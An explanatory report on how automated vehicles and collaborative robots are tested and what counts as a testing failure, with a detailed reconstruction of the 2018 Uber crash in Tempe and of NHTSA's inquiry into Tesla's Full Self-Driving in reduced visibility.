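# Testing failures that caused harm in autonomous vehicles and collaborative robots

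## How automated vehicles and robots are tested, and what counts as a testing failure

Automated vehicles and collaborative robots are software-controlled machines that move among people. An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for some or all of a journey. A collaborative robot, often a jointed arm in a factory or warehouse, works within reach of people with no fence between them. A growing share of the software in both comes from machine learning, in which developers fit a program to many examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

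Automated vehicles and robots have injured and killed people. An Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and during 2026 US federal agencies were examining crashes or traffic violations by cars from Tesla, Waymo and Avride. Automated vehicles may still be safer than human drivers overall. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. But a car that is safer than people on average can still hurt someone through a fault that brief testing would have found. Judging whether testing failed in a particular case requires knowing roughly how the software works and how developers check it.

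### From sensor data to movement

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all of the driving, at least under set conditions. Most systems divide the work into stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

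If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, the car's perception system detects a cyclist 30 metres ahead, the prediction system places the cyclist in the middle of the lane two seconds later, the planner slows the car and the control system applies the brakes. If the perception system mistakes the cyclist for a signpost, the prediction system treats the object as stationary, and the planner may direct the car through the spot where the cyclist is about to be, even if the planner itself is working correctly. Errors in early stages therefore affect the later ones. A robot arm sharing a bench with a worker can go through much the same stages, although many such robots have no learned perception and rely on fixed limits to speed and force.

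Developers use machine learning more in some stages of driving than in others. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 people who test these systems or do research on them. About 95% of the perception modules they described used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Planning mixed learned methods with hand-written rules, while most respondents who worked on control used long-established classical algorithms. Researchers outnumbered industry engineers in the sample, so the figures show a general pattern rather than exact shares for the whole field. A fifth of the respondents worked on end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands, and none of them reported testing the network with full access to its inner workings. Waymo describes a system that falls between the modular and end-to-end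 designs, in which learned models perceive, predict and generate the car's path, and a separate layer of onboard software then verifies that path.

Machine learning makes software harder to test. An ordinary test compares what a program does with a written specification of what it should do. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, assumes that this specification exists and is complete. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued that learned perception breaks this assumption, and asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Developers can write a partial one. For example, the paper suggests a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. But no list of such rules separates people from everything else on a street, so developers train the system on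 examples, and the training set takes the place of the specification. That set is bound to be incomplete, and it may contain few dangerous cases because they are rare.

Faults can therefore occur in conditions that no document would lead a tester to check. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a simple search for such a fault, in which experiments varied a pedestrian's size, clothing brightness and the weather. The detector was unreliable with children throughout the experiments. With fog set to 50%, it consistently missed children over five runs, whereas its detection of adults was only occasionally late. Five runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they were enough to find the fault without a written requirement to detect children in fog.

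### Driver assistance and automated driving

What a test has to establish depends on who is driving. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. According to PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the person is driving while the features are on at levels up to 2, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, but is not driving while they are on at Level 3 and above.

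Level 1 automation helps the driver with either steering or speed, and Level 2 helps with both. A Level 3 system drives under set conditions but may require the person to take over. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's first Level 3 system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Level 4 systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, need no human fallback inside their operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they are designed for). A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

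Product names do not reliably indicate the level of automation. The US vehicle-safety regulator classes Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" as a driver-assistance system because a human must watch the road and remains responsible. Tests of such a system should cover the car together with a driver of ordinary attentiveness. An ADS must drive without human supervision, so SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes crash avoidance among the functions an ADS performs.

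### The usual sequence of tests

Developers generally begin with recordings they already own. They label the objects in them, train the model on one part and score it on the rest, the held-out data. For a pedestrian detector a common score is recall:

recall = pedestrians found ÷ (pedestrians found + pedestrians missed)

This kind of scoring is quick, repeatable and good for comparing two versions of a model, but it averages results, which can hide failures in rare cases. If a held-out set has 10,000 pedestrians, ten of whom are children in fog, a detector that misses only those ten children scores 99.9%. The software also cannot change what happens next in a recording, so a score cannot show whether a late detection would have ended in a crash. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that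 tests on recordings and tests with the vehicle in motion can give different results about which inputs cause failures.

Simulation supplies the missing feedback, because when the simulated car brakes, its sensors receive a different scene. A developer can simulate a child stepping out from behind a van ten thousand times without putting a real child at risk. But the road, traffic, sensors and tyres are all approximations. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where the simulator is easier than the real road and hides a real failure, from false alarms, where it produces failures that the real vehicle never has.

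A badly chosen scenario can mislead testers even in a perfect simulator. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) criticises many published tests for putting the car in situations where no vehicle could avoid a crash, such as another driver cutting in too late for braking to help. Failing such a test reveals nothing about the software, and neither does passing one that is too easy. For example, if a car meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it carry on, a careful system and a reckless one will both pass. The researchers also tested eight openly available autopilots and found most of them inconsistent, so passing a hard version of a scenario did not guarantee passing an easier one. Testers who try only the extremes and assume the cases in between are safe may therefore miss failures.

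Closed-track tests use a real car with real sensors and brakes, while dummies or hired drivers stand in for other road users. These tests catch timing and stopping-distance errors that a simulator misses, but they are slow, and a foam dummy on a rail does not hesitate or turn back as a real child might. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues note in *Challenges for the evaluation of automated driving systems* that standard protocols exist only for some driver-assistance and active-safety technologies.

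Developers next test the vehicles on public roads, with a safety operator on board who must take over when the system errs. Waymo (2022) reported driving more than 2.7 million miles this way in San Francisco in a single year, after simulation and closed-course work. Public roads produce situations that test designers did not anticipate, but they also expose the public to the failures that the tests are meant to find. The main protection is the operator, whose reliability is doubtful. In May 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry into Avride, a robotaxi company that works with Uber, after 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas with human monitors in the cars. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reports that a monitor was noted as attempting to intervene in only one of the incidents. Some of the crashes began with another driver turning into the robotaxi,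 so a monitor's inaction was not always a lapse. Prompt takeovers also prevent developers from seeing what the software would have done, so they have to reconstruct it in simulation.

The last stage is driverless service, with the company monitoring its fleet. Waymo maintains that simulation and driving with a test driver cannot fully reproduce what its cars encounter when they drive without one. This is probably true, so some faults will first appear around paying passengers and passers-by. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) describe in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* how the company connects the stages. It predicts a release's performance from simulation, closed-course and road tests, reviews the release against twelve criteria, and later checks the predictions against field data. They hold that no single method is sufficient. Regulators have come to a similar view.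 In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for ADS, which require simulation, track testing, real-world trials and continued monitoring after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

Collaborative robots usually go through a shorter version of this sequence. They move from simulation to a trial cell and then to the customer's floor, where the layout and task may differ from those in the trial.

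### Who investigates harm

Two federal bodies in the United States examine harm on the road, and they ask different questions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates selected highway events, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot enforce them, but companies typically adopt them, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the purpose of its investigations is not to assign blame or liability. A probable cause is also narrower than a full explanation. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB's report on the Tempe death, gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause, although the software had tracked the victim for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying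 her as a pedestrian.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a recall. Its defects office investigates whether a defect presents an unreasonable risk to safety. The office normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it demands information from the manufacturer. It then closes the case, secures a recall or upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, a detailed technical study. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the evaluation and 18 months for the analysis, but cases can take much longer. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD system that began in October 2024 and was upgraded 17 months later.

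Manufacturers must report safety defects themselves, and many recalls start that way. If problems persist after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy worked. It opened one on November 9, 2026 for 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because cars had kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

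When a robot injures a worker, the case goes to a workplace regulator. In the United States this is usually the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which asks whether the employer broke a safety standard or left a recognised hazard in place. Its findings tend to concern guards, training and shutdown procedures, and may barely cover the robot's software.

### Three questions that define a testing failure

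None of these bodies has to decide whether a developer tested its software well enough. An official finding of operator error, or of a defect, therefore leaves that matter open. A harmful event is a testing failure if the answer to each of the following is yes:

1. Did learned software contribute to the harm?
2. Could a feasible test have exposed the fault beforehand?
3. Did the developer omit that test, or ignore its result?

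"Contribute" is deliberately weaker than "cause". A distracted operator does not cancel the fault in the software that the operator was there to watch.

A test should count as feasible only if the developer had reason to run it at the time. This means that the situation was inside the operational design domain, the tools existed, and the cost was modest compared with the possible harm. Judging by hindsight would make every accident a testing failure, because an engineer can write a scenario that reproduces any crash after it happens. Testing for children in fog easily meets this standard, but testing for a mattress falling off a bridge in front of a motorcyclist perhaps does not.

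Whether the developer skipped the test is often the hardest thing to establish, because companies seldom publish their test records. Even Favarò and colleagues, who are unusually open about Waymo's release criteria, leave out the numerical targets. Much of what outsiders know comes from investigators who can demand documents. When the records are unavailable, we don't know whether the test was skipped, and it would be wrong to classify the event either way.

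The definition excludes harm caused by random hardware faults, design choices and operator error. No test of the learned software would have found a random hardware fault, such as a cracked sensor cable. A design choice is a limitation that the developer knew of and accepted, such as Tesla's move from 2021 to cameras without radar. One can dispute that choice without alleging that anybody skipped a test, but it did create a need to test whether the system detects that glare or dust has degraded its cameras, which is the subject of NHTSA's engineering analysis. Operator error means that a person with working equipment and adequate information did the wrong thing. If many operators make the same mistake, though, a trial with ordinary users would probably have shown it, and calling it operator error can obscure a possible testing failure.

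A collision that is unavoidable in its last second may have been avoidable several seconds earlier, which makes unavoidable collisions hard to identify. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by the company's own model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, no ordinary driver could have avoided her once she appeared. NHTSA is examining the moments before that, including how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time.

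Two invented cases illustrate the definition. In the first, a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus misclassifies a patient in a wheelchair as a parked trolley. Its software predicts that the patient will stay still, so the shuttle does not yield, and it hits the patient and breaks their leg. Wheelchairs are to be expected at a hospital, and the developer's simulator included a wheelchair model, but nobody had run a test with it. The answer to all three of the definition's questions is therefore yes. The answers would be the same if the developer had run the test, seen the shuttle fail, and released the software anyway.

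Suppose a robot arm is packing boxes beside a worker. Its learned perception detects the worker's hand in time and the software commands a stop, but a brake part has snapped and the arm drops onto the hand. Even if the injury is worse than the patient's, this is not a testing failure in this sense, because the learned software worked correctly.

The same questions apply to a near miss, an event in which a machine did something that could readily have injured a person but nobody was hurt. Near misses are valuable evidence because the same fault can cause either a near miss or an injury, and near misses are more frequent. Waymo's estimates of collision risk draw on near collisions as well as actual ones, according to Favarò and colleagues. The causes of a near miss can be as hard to separate as those of a crash. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a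 query to a remote assistance agent, who gives advice but does not steer. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary account. The query was whether this was a school bus with active signals, the agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The agent was wrong, but the software also acted on the wrong answer while the bus's red lights were flashing in front of the car. A test that deliberately gives the software wrong answers would not be difficult to run.

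## Recognising an object and predicting its path

An automated car can detect a person in good time and still hit her if its software misjudges what she is and where she is going. This happened in Tempe on the night of March 18, 2018. A Volvo XC90 running Uber's developmental automated driving system was travelling at about 44 mph along North Mill Avenue when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The safety operator was looking at her phone. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car struck her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

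### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash describes how Uber's software predicted the paths of objects it detected. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then assigned the object a goal based on the label. For example, a vehicle in a travel lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The software used this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate possible paths.

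Several rules made this method fragile. The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured velocity to predict a crossing, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

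It never did so in Tempe. The NTSB compiled the following timeline from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static and left lane, alternating |
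| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |

None of these predictions showed her crossing the road. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the tracking history that showed she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assumed her goal was to travel along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, as if she were a fixed obstacle. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car into the space she was about to enter. Within 0.3 seconds, the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

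Her earlier positions were enough to predict the crossing without any label. At 5.6 seconds before impact she was about 10 feet from the median kerb. By 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which the NTSB's road measurements place about 20 feet from the kerb. She had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walk of about 1.8 m/s. At the same speed and in the same direction, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane and reach the edge of the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The lidar detected her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. At 3.9 seconds the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away, and steady braking at only 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it.

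Real tracks are noisier than this, and many people who walk towards a lane stop at its edge, so a car that slowed for all of them would often slow needlessly. But at 74 metres a needless slowdown does little harm, and the software could have cancelled it if she had stopped.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. When the software recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not alert the operator when this second began.

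Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard that did not exist and make an extreme manoeuvre. That concern is reasonable, since a car that brakes hard when there is no hazard may be hit from behind. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the back of the test car, although hard braking is only one possible cause of such crashes.

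If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits; otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe, because Uber had left such emergencies to the operator, who was supposed to distinguish real dangers from software errors. Perversely, the system therefore withheld its strongest braking when a collision had become certain. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

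A one-second wait is tolerable only if the software recognises emergencies well over a second before impact. In Tempe, that time had already passed while the software kept changing the object's label. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive person to respond.

### What braking could have achieved

The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation. Between 1.2 seconds and impact the car covered about 22.3 metres, starting at 19.3 m/s (43.2 mph). If it had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² for the whole of that distance:

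impact speed² = 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 60, so impact speed ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph

An impact at 17 mph carries about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. Stopping completely within 22.3 metres required braking at about 8.4 m/s², or 0.85 g, which was more than Uber's software permitted. Tempe police determined that the car could average 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in 20.7 metres, 1.6 metres short of the pedestrian.

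This calculation ignores brake delay, the time a car needs to process a command and build up brake pressure. At 19.3 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.9 metres to the stopping distance, more than the whole margin, so full braking at 1.2 seconds would more likely have ended in a slow impact than a stop. Uber's jerk limit has an even larger effect. If deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing action suppression alone would therefore have changed little. On the other hand, the calculation treats her as standing still. With ideal braking at 7 m/s², the car would have arrived nearly half a second later, and she would have walked another 0.8 metres in that time.

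The NTSB's analysis gives an earlier deadline. It found that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site, which means no later than 2.0 seconds before impact. The investigators calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g, and they appear to have compared this directly with the time remaining. But the car would slow as it braked, so it would travel only about 21 metres in those 2.1 seconds, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. The NTSB's deadline therefore includes a margin of almost a second, which is sensible for a human driver. By either calculation, once 1.2 seconds remained, only braking beyond Uber's limit could have prevented the collision.

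The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, City Safety, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake module could not rank competing commands from the two systems. For the investigation, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

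However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so it left out the kind of failure that occurred in Uber's software. Its results also look somewhat optimistic given the product's stated limits. The NTSB gives City Safety's maximum speed reduction for a pedestrian as 28 mph, which would leave a car travelling at 43 mph still moving at about 15 mph. Physical tests provide less precise but more convincing support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would very probably have made the crash less severe and may well have prevented it.

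### Labels that change from frame to frame

The usual accuracy test checks whether the label in each frame is right, but safe driving depends on what the whole system does with a sequence of labels. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and labels a pedestrian correctly in 90% of them. If every tenth frame is wrong, the label changes twice a second, and Uber's rule would reset her tracking history each time, so it would never be longer than nine frames. If all the errors come at the start, while she is far away, the software has a long history by the time she is close. The two detectors have the same accuracy, but only the second would support a good prediction. A system that labelled her a vehicle throughout, but kept her positions and gave them more weight than the assumed goal, might also have braked in time.

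A roadside lidar tracker scored well on classification even though its labels were unstable. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) compared each object's true class with the label the software gave it for most of its track. By that measure, 47 of 48 tracks were correct. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, whom the software labelled a pedestrian. But within a single track, the label could pass through several classes while the software was still estimating the object's size. The paper suggests adding memory so that the classifier favours the most probable class over the whole track.

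Researchers have begun to measure this instability directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, defines a flip rate:

flip rate = label changes ÷ pairs of consecutive observations of the same physical sign

According to the paper, a system that always gives the same wrong label has a perfect flip rate of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) compared consecutive frames of drone video and found that between 15.73% and 29.47% of pixels changed label, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from the camera's own motion, but correcting for it in one model reduced average flicker across five scenes only from 30.25% to 26.24%. Street scenes filmed from a car may give different figures, but the results show that flicker is common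 in current models and that camera motion does not explain most of it.

Processing several frames together reduces the problem. *DetAny4D* (2025) reports that a detector designed for video produced object boxes that varied 10% to 30% less from frame to frame than those of leading single-frame detectors. However, software that is slow to abandon a label is also slow to correct a wrong one, and *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that past data can introduce noise that interferes with detection.

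Another remedy is to give the prediction software the probability of each possible class. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), this software typically receives only the most likely class. If perception puts an object at 51% bicycle and 49% pedestrian, the prediction software receives only "bicycle", and a tiny change in the image can switch the label to "pedestrian". The survey cites work in which passing on all the probabilities improved predictions when the class was uncertain. In Tempe, this might have kept a crossing pedestrian among the possibilities, provided that the software could predict a crossing path for pedestrians.

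### Objects of unknown type

No list of classes covers everything that can appear on a road, so the software needs a category such as "other". Uber's mistake was to assume that an object of unknown type was not moving, when an object can move whether or not the software can classify it.

Recognising that an object is unknown is itself difficult. For *DriveOSS* (2026), Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues recorded 52 real driving scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions. They trained models on 19 known classes, then tested them on scenes that also contained unfamiliar objects, such as ladders, shopping carts and office chairs. When they set the best method to catch 95% of the lidar points on unfamiliar objects, it also flagged 32.66% of the points on familiar ones. Because unfamiliar objects account for very few points in a scene, false flags far outnumbered correct ones. Of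 all the points that the method marked as unknown or that really were unknown, 1.07% were both.

A car that braked for every such flag could hardly drive. Uber tried to solve this false-alarm problem with action suppression. The benchmark is harder than a car's real task in one respect, because the models see only single frames. Over several frames, an object moving across the road stands out from the background whatever its class. But Yan and colleagues also found that adding cameras to lidar did not consistently help models find unknown objects, so better sensors alone may not solve the problem.

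Occupancy networks estimate which parts of the space around the car are filled, so they can represent an obstacle without first assigning it to a known class. This removes labels as a source of instability, but Yu and colleagues found that the networks' output also flickers from frame to frame, which harms decision-making.

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, which is a common sight. Uber's software had separate classes for pedestrians and bicycles, and it alternated between labels, perhaps partly because neither class fitted the combination. Testing each class separately would not have revealed this problem.

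### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Most perception scores count a missed parked car in the next lane the same as a missed person directly ahead. *EPSM* (2025) shows how misleading this can be. In its example, a car approaches a junction while its perception system misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections in one number, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detects most other things. A score that accounts for danger falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the vehicle gets closer. The two kinds of score differ in the situations that matter for safety, but the researchers chose this scenario to make their point and say that the scores agree in most situations.

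Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, weight each error by the manoeuvre it would demand. For a missed object they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. For a stationary object in the car's path, their equations reduce to:

required braking = speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − speed × reaction time))

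If the mislabelled woman in Tempe is counted as a missed obstacle in the car's path, their reaction time of 0.3 seconds gives a required braking rate of about 3 m/s² at 3.9 seconds before impact, which they class as moderate. At 1.2 seconds, the required rate is more than 11 m/s², above their scale's cap of 10 m/s². A frame-by-frame score would record the same error both times.

A phantom, a detected object that is not there, is scored by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, a detector with 36,239 phantom cars would have caused about 50% more needless braking than another with 40,172, because its phantoms lasted longer. A third system, which combined lidar with cameras, reduced needless braking by more than 90% compared with the first but missed more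 real cars, 3,865 against 3,252. Developers who tune a system to avoid false alarms therefore need to check both needless braking and missed cars.

Kaul and colleagues set thresholds for serious errors, and between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below them. Even the serious category is too broad, since about 90% of the missed cars it included from the nuScenes dataset were not in the vehicle's path. The method ignores lanes and maps, and the researchers recommend using it to find failures worth examining, not to certify a system as safe.

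So far, the evidence on whether such metrics predict crashes comes from simulation. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that penalises a detector for placing an object farther away than it is or for failing to cover the side that faces the car. In their earlier simulations, a combined metric that includes this score had a correlation with collision rate of strength 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual benchmark figure. They also trained an end-to-end driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a similar pattern in planning, the stage after detection. In its small sample of eight planning methods, driving performance in simulation correlated strongly with a score that included safety and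 progress (0.90), but not significantly with how closely the planned path matched a human driver's recorded path (−0.36).

A more direct approach is to corrupt the perception system's output and observe what the car does. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with an artificial perception error. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A steady error in position brought cars closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. The study did not include changing labels, but a tester could inject them in the same way. Such a test of Uber's software would have shown what happened to the predicted path of a crossing object when its label changed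 every few tenths of a second.

### The missing test and Uber's changes

Uber had reason to test for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people doing so, and their training covered it. The test was also feasible, as Thatcham later showed with a dummy. The definition of a testing failure also requires that Uber omitted the test or ignored its result, which can be established without the test records. The software assigned no crossing goal to such pedestrians and discarded their recorded movements whenever their label changed, so it would very probably have failed if Uber had run the test often enough. It might have passed a few runs if the classifier had happened to label the dummy consistently as a pedestrian. Uber therefore either did not test this situation adequately or continued driving on public roads despite the result.

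Leaving out jaywalkers became lethal in combination with unstable labels and the rule that discarded tracking history. Finding such combinations is a central purpose of testing a whole system, so the case belongs in this report even though the omission was partly a known design limitation, which the definition excludes.

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with different software. It kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the higher jerk limit and no suppression, the earlier calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph instead of 35. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's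 emergency braking could remain active.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB. This is good evidence that the changes addressed the Tempe failure, but engineers can usually prevent a crash in a replay when they already know which crash it is. The evidence on false alarms was weaker. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, well below the speed of the car in Tempe.

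## Operating conditions and knowing when they are exceeded

In Tempe the sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software misinterpreted the data. Software can also fail because of conditions around the car, such as fog, a flooded road or a road closed by a work crew. No developer can build a system that drives in all conditions, so safety depends partly on whether the system detects that it can no longer drive well, and on what it does next.

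### Three problems that need different tests

A car may leave its operational design domain, its sensors may degrade, or it may receive data unlike its training data. One fog bank can cause all three at once, which is perhaps why people often treat them as the same problem, but a test for one can easily miss the others.

A car leaves its operational design domain when it meets conditions that its developer excluded. The domain is a written list, and a regulator may have to approve it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded domain for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Because the limits are written down, a tester can take the car across each one and check that it detects the change and stops, or does not set out at all. If the domain excludes flooded roads, the tester can flood a track to increasing depths and repeat the run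 at different speeds.

Sensor degradation means that sensors deliver less information than usual, which can happen even in conditions the domain permits. Low sun can wash out part of a camera image, and dust scatters light before it reaches the lens. In its current Tesla inquiry, NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car's own equipment can offset, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. To test for degradation, engineers can reduce visibility in measured steps and record how far away the system still detects a vehicle or a person and how soon it warns the driver.

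Clean sensors can still produce out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the examples the system was trained on. A sharp image can show an object or road layout that was missing from the training data, and a sensor check won't reveal the problem. Ordinary held-out data is a poor test for this because it usually comes from the same recordings as the training data. Testers have to keep whole categories out of training and then present them to the system, as Yan and colleagues did for *DriveOSS*.

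### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, it also introduced a degradation detection system. This software is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver in time to take over. The warning is very important in a driver-assistance system because a driver who can see the road clearly may not realise that the cameras' view is degraded.

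On November 28, 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. The death is the only one in NHTSA's inquiry. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the victim as a pedestrian and the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla filed the required crash report seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, covering four crash reports and an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

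By March 18, 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. A separate inquiry covers traffic violations by cars using FSD.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The agency found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures probably have a common source, because if glare hides the car in front, the detector has to use the same washed-out images to detect that something is missing.

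Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and estimated that its updated detector may have affected three of them if the cars had had it. Those three crashes might still have happened, and by Tesla's estimate the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

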